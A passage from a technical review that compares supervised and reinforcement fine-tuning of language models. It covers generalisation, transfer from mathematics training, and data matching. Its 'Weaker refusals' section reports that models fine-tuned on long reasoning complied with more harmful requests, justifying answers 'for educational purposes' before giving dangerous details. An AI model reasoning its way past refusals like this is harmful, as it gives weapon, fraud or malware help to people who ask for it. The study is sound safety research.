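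Lin and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to SFT for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. The penalty preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, partly by preventing it from learning the task. With the heaviest penalty, Llama scored between 0.48 and 0.67 on renamed Sokoban moves, but it solved only 15% of ordinary card hands, down from 71%.

### How fair the comparison with RFT was

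The winning SFT models were trained on answers from an RFT-trained model, after a grader had removed the incorrect ones. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RFT, and that the result still works when the rules change. It doesn't show that SFT could achieve this with ordinary demonstrations. A developer using the same method would first need a grader and an RFT run, or another source of reasoning.

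Because every correct answer out of 16 was kept, one prompt could also have many solutions. Hou and colleagues found that the number of correct answers itself matters, so written reasoning may not account for all the gains in that column.

The RFT baseline was weak on Sokoban, where Llama scored only 0.43 on the puzzles it had trained on, less than half the score of plain SFT. A model that has hardly learned the task is weak evidence of how well RFT generalises. The low score may be partly because the Sokoban grader, like the street-navigation one, gave full reward only for the expert's move (1 point, against 0.1 for any other well-formed reply), even if another move also led to a solution. The card game is a better comparison because its grader accepted any valid equation and RFT scored above 0.9 on ordinary hands with both models. SFT with both repairs still beat RFT by 9 to 13 points when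 face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* also does not specify whether its RFT baseline was trained on varied or fixed prompts, and the code released with it lists RFT data of both kinds. For every method, Lin and colleagues picked the checkpoint by its test scores, which raises the same problem as in Jin and colleagues' rerun.

A more basic objection is that the researchers knew what was going to change. They varied the names of the moves in training and then tested on other names, which makes the out-of-distribution test close to an in-distribution one. A company that fine-tunes a model on its refund policy can vary the refund period in the training prompts, but only if it realises that the period may change. Chu and colleagues' RFT models, by contrast, were trained under one rule and did not get worse under another. The rerun shows, on two tasks and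 two model families, that SFT does not have to memorise. It did not test whether SFT is as safe as RFT when nobody has foreseen the change.

### Fixed prompts in other experiments

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that SFT with a single instruction often makes a model less sensitive to changes in wording, although one might expect the opposite if a fixed prompt teaches a model to ignore its instructions. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tested them with ten paraphrases. The standard deviation of the smallest model's ranking score across the paraphrases fell from 0.09 before SFT to about 0.03 after (on a scale from 0 to 1). The variation shrank by 54% to 71% at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but there was no reliable change at 8 billion.

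The two findings are compatible. A paraphrase doesn't change the right answer, so a model that no longer uses the details of its instruction does no worse and may even be more consistent. In Sokoban with renamed moves, the right answer depends on the instruction. The fixed-prompt explanation therefore gives reason to expect failures only when the instruction's meaning changes, not just its wording.

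RFT can also make a model depend on the prompt template used in training. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to answer questions about exam problems, medical images and documents. When they changed the template but kept the questions the same, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points over seven benchmarks. The model before RFT lost almost no accuracy. On pathology images, RFT had raised accuracy from 43.0% to 48.1%, but under the new templates the RFT model scored 41.4%, a point below the model before RFT. Training with several templates cut the average loss to 1.1 points. These losses are far smaller than the collapse in Sokoban, but the tests are not equivalent, because a new template does not change which answer is correct.

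Variety helps RFT in mathematics too. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 13 to 35 prompt templates in training. Its three small models scored between 1.1 and 3.8 points higher, averaged over five benchmarks, than when trained on one template with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In RFT, however, variety in the prompt has an effect only if the grader checks for it. The models ignored the templates' varied instructions until a reward was added for following each template's format. Lin and colleagues' SFT models could not ignore their instructions in this way, because an answer with the wrong name for a move would not match the training data.

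### New combinations of known parts

Sokoban and the card game test new rules and harder puzzles. A model may also need to combine familiar parts in new ways, which is somewhere between answering a new question of the same type and answering a harder one. For example, someone who knows "turn left and run" and "walk and jump twice" can work out "jump twice and turn left". *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares SFT and RFT on four benchmarks that test this.

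In SCAN, the simplest benchmark, the model translates commands into actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In COGS it produces the logical structure of a sentence, and in GeoQuery and CFQ it writes database queries that would answer a question such as "Who directed Elysium?". The training data contains every part and every rule for combining parts, but not the combinations used in the test. Fu and Liu used Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since RFT from scratch was unstable, they began with some SFT and then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for an exact match. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three runs.

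| Benchmark and what is new in the test | Llama, SFT | Llama, RFT | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, combinations with "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS, sentence structures | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, query templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
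| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

RFT scored higher in every row, but mostly by a few points. GeoQuery has fewer than 300 questions in each test, so its gains amount to 4 to 11 questions. SCAN and CFQ have thousands, so their gains are more reliable. The largest gain was on longer action sequences, but RFT still got more than three quarters of those answers wrong, and accuracy fell further as the sequences grew longer.

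Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gave partial credit for containing the right parts and having the right pattern, and the results were about as good. By the published definitions, this reward would seem to give full marks to some wrong answers. For "jump twice and turn left", the wrong answer LTURN LTURN JUMP contains both of the right actions and repeats the first one, as the correct answer does.

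To find out why SFT did worse, they looked at wrong answers on GeoQuery and CFQ. They split each wrong answer into overlapping three-token fragments, such as `answer state next_to`, and counted how often each fragment occurs in the training answers. They left out fragments that also occur in the correct answer, because those could come from getting part of the answer right. The remaining fragments from SFT models' mistakes were more common in the training answers than those from RFT models' mistakes. This suggests that when SFT models get a new combination wrong, they tend to reuse pieces of familiar ones.

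This resembles the Sokoban models that kept answering "right", though the evidence is less direct. The two methods fail on different questions, so the comparison uses different sets of mistakes. The partial-credit reward also reduced copying more than the exact-match reward did, most clearly on CFQ, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. This suggests that copying is only part of the problem.

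On the longer SCAN sequences, a single answer was correct 11.0% of the time after SFT and 18.6% after RFT with the exact-match reward. When Fu and Liu drew ten answers and counted a question as solved if any was right, both methods solved 23.8%. This suggests that RFT made correct answers more likely on the first try, but that the SFT model could already produce nearly all of them within ten tries.

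The SFT side of this comparison used neither of Lin and colleagues' fixes, varied prompts and written-out reasoning. Its demonstrations contained only the final sequence or query. The small margins in the table could well disappear with better demonstrations, and one later experiment supports that suspicion.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) uses a small programming language for transforming coloured grids, in which Qwen3-8B had no ability before training. The model sees three pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns each input into its output. Some two-step programs can be replaced by a single command. For example, a horizontal flip and a vertical flip together make a half turn, which has its own command. Other programs need two steps, but the three pairs shown also fit a simpler program.

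Ma and Anand trained the model on 450 one-step examples and 100 two-step examples, then tested it on new two-step problems with 64 attempts at each. The model solved 18.3% when the two-step training examples needed both steps and the grids ruled out one-step solutions. It solved 6.9% when the programs were of the same kind but the grids were carelessly chosen, and less than 1% when the programs could be shortened. As with the fixed prompts, the model learned a shortcut from SFT whenever the data allowed one.

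RFT could not make up for poor demonstrations. GRPO never got above 1% on two-step problems when it started from a model trained only on one-step examples. When it started from a model trained on good two-step examples, it added 2.1 points at 64 attempts, but the gain vanished at 512. Increasing the number of good examples from 100 to 250 raised the score to 33.6% without any RFT.

Other studies have reached different conclusions on whether RFT can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models acquire new skills in RFT by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that this depends on the SFT data. In its experiments on chained algebra problems, RFT extended a model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts if the SFT data had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement if SFT had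 covered only the separate skills. Ma and Anand suggest that prior exposure explains the conflict, since RFT has something to reinforce if the model has met similar combinations during pretraining, and their grid language was new to the model. Fu and Liu's gains fit this account, because their RFT models had already practised other combinations during SFT.

Training tasks matter as much in RFT as demonstrations do in SFT. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RFT on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, whereas RFT on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

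## Training on mathematics alone: transfer to science, code and conversation

The card games, box puzzles and grammars all test a model on altered versions of its training task. A developer who fine-tunes a model on mathematics also needs to know how the training affects its other abilities, such as writing code, answering science questions or drafting an email. Mathematics is a popular training subject because a program can check the final number, and many researchers hope the reasoning a model learns from it will carry over to other subjects.

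### An audit of published models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 openly available models that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. They used twelve benchmarks, divided into mathematics, other reasoning, and what they call non-reasoning. The other reasoning benchmarks cover science, code, planning and medicine. The non-reasoning benchmarks cover conversation about a passage, following instructions, common sense about time, and spotting invented facts.

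To compare models of different strength, they defined a transferability index. For each benchmark b in a group g, take the model's gain over its starting model as a fraction of the starting score, and average these gains over the group. Then divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{start}}}{R_b^{\text{start}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

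R_b is the score on benchmark b, and B_g is the set of benchmarks in the group. For example, SFT raised the four mathematics scores of the model OpenThinker2-7B by 369%, 308%, 21% and 32%, an average of 183%. Its four non-reasoning scores fell by 84%, 29%, 40% and nearly 100%, an average of 63%. The index for the non-reasoning group is therefore −63/183, or about −35 on the scale of 100.

All nine SFT models with a published index had negative values for the non-reasoning group, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RFT models had positive values.

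However, seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, while all six RFT models started from untuned base versions, which have less conversational skill to lose. This difference strongly affects the comparison on IFEval, a test of mechanical instructions such as putting a title in brackets. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, scored 47.7% after training, and SimpleRL-7B, an RFT model from the same family, scored 48.4%. The index counts this as a 40% loss for OpenThinker2-7B, whose starting model scored 80.0%, and a 2% gain for SimpleRL-7B, whose starting model scored 47.4%.

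### The same questions for both methods

The controlled experiment removes that problem. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an untuned model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics questions. For SFT, they had the larger Qwen3-32B answer the questions and kept only answers with the correct final result. Qwen3-32B can write a long chain of thought first or answer directly, so they trained one SFT model on each kind of answer. For RFT, they used GRPO, with 16 rollouts per question and a reward for a correct final answer.

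Both methods went through the questions about one and a half times, but RFT used far more answers. SFT used about 70,000 demonstrations, counting repeats, while RFT scored more than a million rollouts (140 steps of 512 questions with 16 rollouts each). Hou and colleagues later addressed this mismatch.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct answers | RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
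| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics, mixed difficulty | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
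| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RFT and SFT with long reasoning did about equally well in mathematics and were also close in science. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 52.0% and 55.7% is about one problem. On code, RFT improved the model by 11 points, while both kinds of SFT made it worse. The gap of nearly 19 points between RFT and SFT with long reasoning is far too large to be due to chance on a test of 511 problems. The scores in the last three rows need a closer look, although the gaps there look even worse for SFT.

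### Scores below chance

HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text, such as an answer to a question, contains invented information. The model must reply yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. The 2.3% score most likely means that the scoring program couldn't find a yes or no in most of the replies, because a model with readable replies would have to identify the right answer and give the opposite nearly every time to score that low. Even the starting model scored below chance, at 35.7%.

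The audit contains good evidence for this explanation. Huan and colleagues also tested the official fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, which can reason at length or answer directly. It scored 70.7% on HaluEval, 90.5% on IFEval and 44.1% on CoQA with reasoning switched off, but 5.5%, 42.9% and 2.6% with reasoning switched on. Forgetting cannot explain the drop, because the model was the same in both tests. Its IFEval score with reasoning on is also almost identical to the 42.3% of the SFT model trained on long reasoning, so much of that model's apparent loss probably comes from the text it now writes before answering.

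However, any user would notice some of the damage. For one prompt, the model had to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The SFT model instead began by thinking aloud, kept returning to the same points for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. The RFT model repeated the request and wrote a usable email, although it left the brackets off the subject line.

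Long reasoning also can't explain the low scores of the other SFT model, which was trained on direct answers and still got 3.3% on HaluEval and 41.4% on IFEval. One guess is that it answered yes/no questions with worked solutions. The loss in coding is less likely to be a scoring problem, because the official Qwen3-14B scored 81.0% on LiveCodeBench with reasoning on, so the evaluation could handle long reasoning there.

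Some of the summary figures in Huan and colleagues' paper do not match the individual scores. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for RFT on the four other-reasoning benchmarks, but the four scores (57.7, 40.6, 65.4, and 40.2 on HeadQA, a medical exam) average 51.0. SFT with long reasoning averages 45.3, so RFT's lead is 5.7 points, not 14.7. Two transferability indices for this group are also wrong. The paper reports 68.6 for SFT with long reasoning and 79.6 for RFT, but recalculating from the individual scores gives 85.7 and 83.9, which puts SFT ahead.

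Neither value is a good measure of transfer, because both depend mostly on ACPBench. The starting model scored only 10.7% on its multiple-choice questions, probably because it often failed to give a readable choice, so any model that learned to answer properly gained more than 500%. Without ACPBench, the index is about −0.5 for SFT and 15 for RFT. Similarly, the RFT model's non-reasoning index falls from 29.3 to 4.6 without CoQA. A model can also get a higher index by learning less mathematics, since the mathematics gain is the divisor. SFT on direct answers has the highest other-reasoning index of the three, 741.5, mainly because its AIME24 score rose by only three points.

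The individual scores are therefore better evidence than the index. They show that RFT on mathematics improved coding and science and did no visible harm elsewhere, while SFT on the same questions improved science but hurt coding. They don't reliably show how much SFT reduced conversational ability.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the same trained models more closely in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*. The two groups share an author, so this is not an independent check. They tested five separate skills: calculation, listing all cases, simulating a process, recalling facts, and finding errors in an argument. RFT left the models with a fairly even profile across these skills. SFT produced strong gains in one or two, often error-finding, but pushed others below the starting model's level. However, the error-finding test required an explicit self-check as well as a correct answer, and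 phrases such as "wait" and "let's recheck" are typical of the long reasoning that SFT models imitate. Some of the gain in error-finding may therefore reflect imitated phrasing rather than improved skill. Bai and colleagues also note that RFT's absolute gains outside mathematics were limited.

### The dip and the recovery

One and a half passes through the data may be too little for SFT on long reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training the same Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics questions, each with one checked answer from Qwen3-32B, including its full chain of thought. After one pass, AIME24 had risen from 14.7% to 44.3%, but LiveCodeBench had gained less than 5 points and IFEval had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3%, consistent with the weak transfer that Huan and colleagues had reported.

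They then trained for eight passes, or 640 steps, and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 | Step 160 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 39.1% | 48.3% | 55.3% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 40.3% | 46.1% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
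| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 45.4% | 58.2% | 61.7% | 68.4% |
| Tokens per GPQA reply | 1,000 | 23,300 | 19,200 | 17,000 | 14,100 | 9,000 |

Performance outside mathematics fell sharply within the first 20 steps, then recovered and rose above its starting level. In the main run, LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3% (other tables in the paper put the GPQA start at 41.8%). Whether SFT on mathematics appears to harm or help the model therefore depends on whether it is tested at step 20 or step 640.

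Reply length helps explain the dip. Models learned to write very long replies before they learned to use the length well. At step 20, the average GPQA reply was 23,300 tokens long and the limit was 32,768, so many replies probably ran out of space before reaching an answer. In one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an equation it could not solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it reached the limit. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

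Ren and colleagues suggest that some earlier failures of SFT to generalise came from stopping too soon. This explanation is convincing for instruction-following, but it doesn't fully account for the coding loss that Huan and colleagues found. Huan and colleagues' SFT run made about 138 updates on 70,000 examples, counting repeats. In Ren and colleagues' run, the LiveCodeBench score was already above its starting value after 80 updates on 20,480 examples, and it also rose in their separate run with a single pass through the data. Something other than training length must therefore also be involved. The two studies used different questions and training schedules, and their LiveCodeBench scores for the same untuned model differ (29.7% and 37.5%).

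Repeating examples helped. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, training for eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and 51.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 46.8% and 45.4% for one pass through 20,000. More varied data still helped when the model saw it repeatedly. Eight passes through the full 20,480 examples gave better results than either run, although this meant processing eight times as much text.

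Training for 16 passes caused harm when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate and kept it constant. The LiveCodeBench score reached 51.3% after four passes and then fell to 30.9%, below the starting model's score, while the AIME24 score fell from 56.7% to 37.0%. Sixteen passes with the normal learning rate and a gradual decay did not cause this damage.

In the card game, Jin and colleagues saw the reverse order: the changed-rule score rose early in SFT and then fell. The demonstrations there did not contain long reasoning, which is harder to learn to use, so the best point to stop training probably depends on what the model has to imitate. Scores also do not always recover. Over the full eight passes, Granite-4.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and InternLM2.5-20B's from 51.1% to 46.9%, even though both models improved greatly in mathematics and code.

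### A comparison with GRPO

Most of the study is about SFT alone, but an appendix compares it with GRPO. Ren and colleagues used the same base model, questions, batch size, reply limit and number of updates for both methods, and ran GRPO with two versions of a reward for correct formatting.

| | Start | SFT | GRPO, format reward only if correct | GRPO, format reward always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
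| AIME24 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 63.3% | 51.2% | 49.3% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| HaluEval | 54.7% | 72.8% | 67.5% | 70.9% |

SFT clearly outperformed GRPO on reasoning, and the results on general abilities were mixed. But Ren and colleagues' GRPO runs hardly learned competition mathematics, while Huan and colleagues' GRPO run had raised the same base model from 13.0% to 55.7% on AIME24. Ren and colleagues' runs are therefore a weak baseline, much like the Sokoban baseline in Lin and colleagues' rerun. Ren and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general ranking, since they did not match total compute and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

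It is more useful to compare the successful runs, although the comparison is rough because neither study trained both methods well under the same conditions. On LiveCodeBench, RFT gained 10.9 points in the earlier study and long SFT gained 17.6 in the later one. On GPQA-Diamond, the gains were 15.1 and 19.2 points, measured from the higher of the two reported starting scores. SFT on mathematics can thus transfer to code and science about as well as RFT, at least when a larger model has supplied full chains of thought.

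The HaluEval row also supports the suspicion about unreadable replies. In this study, SFT on long reasoning from the same teacher model raised the score from 54.7% to 72.8%.

### Poor solutions, a toy game and small models

The choice of solutions mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues kept the same mathematics questions but replaced the teacher's answers with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection in which many solutions are short or skip steps. After eight passes through this data, Qwen3-14B fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 64.2% to 52.8% on IFEval. It even fell on MATH500, from 77.8% to 74.8%.

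When the researchers deleted the chain of thought from the teacher's answers and kept only the final worked solution, LiveCodeBench rose to 40.3%, IFEval to 71.7% and MATH500 to 82.4%, so short solutions were not in themselves the problem. The researchers attribute the difference to the quality of the solutions. But the good solutions also came from a model in the same family as the student, so their style may have been more familiar to it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of familiarity.

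The most surprising training set was Countdown, an arithmetic game like the card game of Chu and colleagues, except that the target need not be 24. Qwen3-32B wrote long solutions to 20,000 of these puzzles, with many failed attempts, checks and fresh starts. SFT on these solutions raised Qwen3-14B from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME24, from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond. SFT on real mathematics questions, with the reasoning removed from the solutions, raised the AIME24 score only to 17.0%.

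A number game contains no chemistry and very little mathematics, so the model must have learned something more general. Ren and colleagues argue that it learned procedures such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Training on code also improves mathematics. SFT on 20,480 programming problems with long reasoning raised the AIME24 score to 60.3%, nearly as high as training on mathematics did.

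The starting model must be able to use these procedures. Countdown training barely changed the mathematics scores of InternLM2.5-20B, which has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out much weaker at mathematics. After training on the mathematics data, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored slightly lower on MATH500 (from 58.9% to 56.2%) and LiveCodeBench (from 9.1% to 7.0%).

The small model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so Ren and colleagues are too harsh in describing its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks. When it failed, it often seems to have been because it didn't finish its answer. Its GPQA replies averaged 28,200 tokens, and its score of 9.4% was far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens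 of times until it ran out of space.

### Weaker refusals

SFT on long mathematical reasoning also made models more willing to help with harmful requests, although the training data contained none. Ren and colleagues tested this with HEx-PHI, a set of 300 requests in areas such as weapons, fraud and malware. GPT-4.1 graded each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full compliance. Qwen3-14B-Base complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% after it. When trained on the same questions and final solutions without the chain of thought, it complied fully with 23.3%.

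The trained model's greater compliance with harmful requests seems to come from the reasoning itself, not from a general improvement in writing complete answers. The version without chains of thought scored even higher for the quality of its ordinary replies, yet complied little more than the starting model. The researchers did not run HEx-PHI on their GRPO models, so RFT on mathematics may or may not have the same effect.

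The replies suggest how the change happens. The starting model often refused in a sentence or two. After training, the model would describe a request as dangerous or illegal, reason that it could answer "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details with a few warnings. A keyword-based detector found such self-justification in 6.3% of replies before training, 31.0% after SFT without chains of thought and 67.3% after SFT with them. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because longer reasoning gives the detector more text to match. Ren and colleagues suspect that the habit of looking for ways around obstacles, which helps the model solve hard equations, also carries over to its own reasons for refusing.

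## Equal amounts of training data: the 2026 comparison by number of answers

In Huan and colleagues' comparison, both methods used the same mathematics questions, but RFT used far more answers, which alone could explain its advantage. Hou and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions fixed and adding answers to the SFT data until both methods had the same number of answers.

The researchers used 17,391 mathematics questions from DAPO, a public dataset, and started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction tuning. RFT used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. SFT made one pass through its demonstrations. They ran five mathematics benchmarks and twelve tests of what they call general reasoning, including science exams, planning problems, exams in Chinese and flight-booking puzzles.

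### Four ways to match the amounts

| What SFT matches | Answers that SFT imitates | Number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One correct answer per question, if 128 attempts produced one | About 15,000 |
| Solvable questions | One correct answer for each question that RFT solved at least once | About 10,000 |
| Correct rollouts | As many correct answers to each question as RFT produced | 39,623 |
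| All rollouts | The same, plus 98,641 answers with a wrong final result | 138,264 |

The answers came from a stronger teacher model (Qwen3-14B) or from the model that RFT had just produced. Hou and colleagues also mixed the two sources in different proportions.

Only 29% of the RFT rollouts were correct, and more than 40% of the questions never got a correct one. In GRPO without a KL penalty, a group of eight failures does not change the model, so roughly 58,000 of the wrong rollouts contributed nothing to RFT. SFT learns from every answer in its dataset. Matching all rollouts equalises the amount of training computation, but SFT makes wrong answers more likely, while RFT makes them less likely.

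SFT on the 10,000 demonstrations that left out the unsolved questions gave about the same mathematics scores as SFT on the set of 15,000, and better general reasoning. Hou and colleagues suggest that questions too hard for the model to solve in RFT can harm generalisation when they are used for SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, gives a similar explanation for RFT's advantage. It argues that RFT concentrates on questions of medium difficulty because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

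### The scores

The two methods performed almost equally well on mathematics. RFT raised the average from 42.7 to 50.9. SFT on one correct answer per question reached 51.3 when the answers came from the RFT model and 50.3 when they came from Qwen3-14B.

On general reasoning, the starting model averaged 33.8 and the RFT model 43.8. The table gives the SFT averages, with standard errors where Hou and colleagues report them.

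| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per question | All rollouts matched |
|---|---|---|
| RFT model | 38.7 | 43.7 ± 0.41 |
| 90% RFT model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 ± 0.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 ± 0.43 |

SFT on the RFT model's answers scored slightly below RFT with the 39,623 correct answers and matched it with all 138,264. SFT on the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B scored 7 points below RFT. Going from one answer per question to the full set added 5.0 points with the RFT model's answers but only 1.8 with Qwen3-14B's.

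The 90/10 mix scored 0.6 points above RFT, which Hou and colleagues describe as better generalisation. The RFT score has a standard error of 0.43, so the gap is about one standard error of the difference if the two scores' errors are independent. These errors reflect only the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs, which Hou and colleagues acknowledge they could not afford to repeat. They also chose the 90/10 mix from several because it scored best on the same tests.

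The best proportion also varied. With one answer per question, a 70/30 mix did best, at 40.1. When the researchers repeated the full-size experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, a 50/50 mix did best, scoring 42.6 against 42.5 for RFT. The 90/10 mix scored 41.3, lower than SFT on the RFT model's answers alone (42.1). SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers alone was again last, at 39.7. Both experiments suggest that RFT and SFT on the RFT model's answers perform about equally, and neither gives good evidence that SFT does better than RFT.

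### Two tests with unreadable answers

MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The RFT model scored 45.7%, but the model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1%. On MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same exam, the scores were 31.8% and 0.8%. The most likely explanation, as with the HaluEval scores in Huan and colleagues' study, is that the scoring program could not find an answer in most replies because they used the wrong format or ran out of space.

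Other studies show that SFT on mathematics does not normally have this effect. Ren and colleagues measured 69.5% on MMLU-Pro after training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics alone. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained the same Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics answers from another Qwen3 model and measured 32.7% or 53.7%, depending on which answers they used.

The two exams make up a sixth of the general reasoning average but account for most of the gap when SFT gets one answer per question. Without them, the averages are 44.7 for RFT, 44.5 for the 70/30 mix, 43.2 for SFT on the RFT model's answers and 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's. The 70/30 mix trailed RFT by 3.7 points averaged across all twelve tests, but trails by only 0.2 without the exams, with about a ninth of the answers. Much of the benefit of the larger datasets may therefore have come from models learning to finish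 their replies and state an answer that the program could read. Hou and colleagues report only the overall averages for those datasets, so this can't be checked from their results.

The same doubt applies to RFT's gain. Nearly 90% of its 10-point improvement comes from four tests: the two MMLU-Pro exams, ACPBench (planning) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The average gain on the other eight was 1.7 points. The starting model scored only 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard here, but Tian and colleagues measured 51.1% for the same model, so it could evidently do far more than this evaluation recorded.

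### The RFT run behind the SFT data

The best SFT dataset for Qwen2.5-7B consisted mostly of answers from a model that RFT had already trained on the same questions. To use this method, a developer would need a grader and a complete RFT run, then would have to sample new answers from the RFT model and run SFT on them. The resulting model would be about as good as the RFT model. The resources needed for this kind of SFT therefore include the RFT run, as they did for Lin and colleagues' demonstrations for Sokoban and the card game.

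Hou and colleagues argue that their method is not distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another, because they controlled the proportions of correct and wrong answers, so the dataset does not match the RFT model's natural output. They also trained on mathematics but tested on other subjects. But a model that imitates 138,000 answers from another model can also pick up that model's general habits, such as how long it reasons and how it presents a result. The equal scores therefore do not show whether SFT could have reached the same level without RFT.

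Hou and colleagues did not include correct answers sampled from the starting model itself, which would have been a useful third source. Collecting them would require a grader but no RFT run. They would also be even closer than the RFT model's answers to what the starting model already writes, and that closeness may be part of why the RFT model's answers worked so well. If they had worked as well as the RFT model's answers, a developer could skip RFT.

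### More answers or more training

SFT on 138,264 demonstrations also involves about nine times as many updates as SFT on 15,000, so longer training could explain the improvement. To check this, Hou and colleagues trained for three passes on the 39,623 correct answers (118,869 examples in total). They also kept four, two or one of the eight answers to each question and trained for two, four or eight passes respectively, so that the total stayed the same. General reasoning was worse with the smaller datasets in both checks, and they concluded that the number of different answers matters more than the amount of computation.

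By contrast, in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, repeating a small dataset worked better than one pass through a large one. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues tested this more widely, with three starting models and examples of long reasoning about mathematics, code and other subjects. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on two mathematics competitions and a science exam after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one pass through 51,200.

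A large part of the difference again came from whether the model finished its answer. Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its replies within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Too many passes can also lower the score. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

The results may be compatible, because the experiments varied different things. In Hou and colleagues' second check, every run trained the model on each question eight times, either with eight different answers or with fewer answers repeated. Kopiczko and colleagues compared training on many questions once with training on a few questions repeatedly. A model may need to train on a question several times and also benefit more from a new answer each time than from a repeated one.

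The checks still omit the most obvious comparison, training on the original 15,000 correct answers for about nine passes. The first check used only correct answers, but several per question, and processed 14% fewer examples than the full run. The second kept answers at random, so most were wrong. SFT with one answer per question could therefore have scored low partly because it was trained too little, especially as Hou and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth of Ren and colleagues'.

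### Learning from wrong answers

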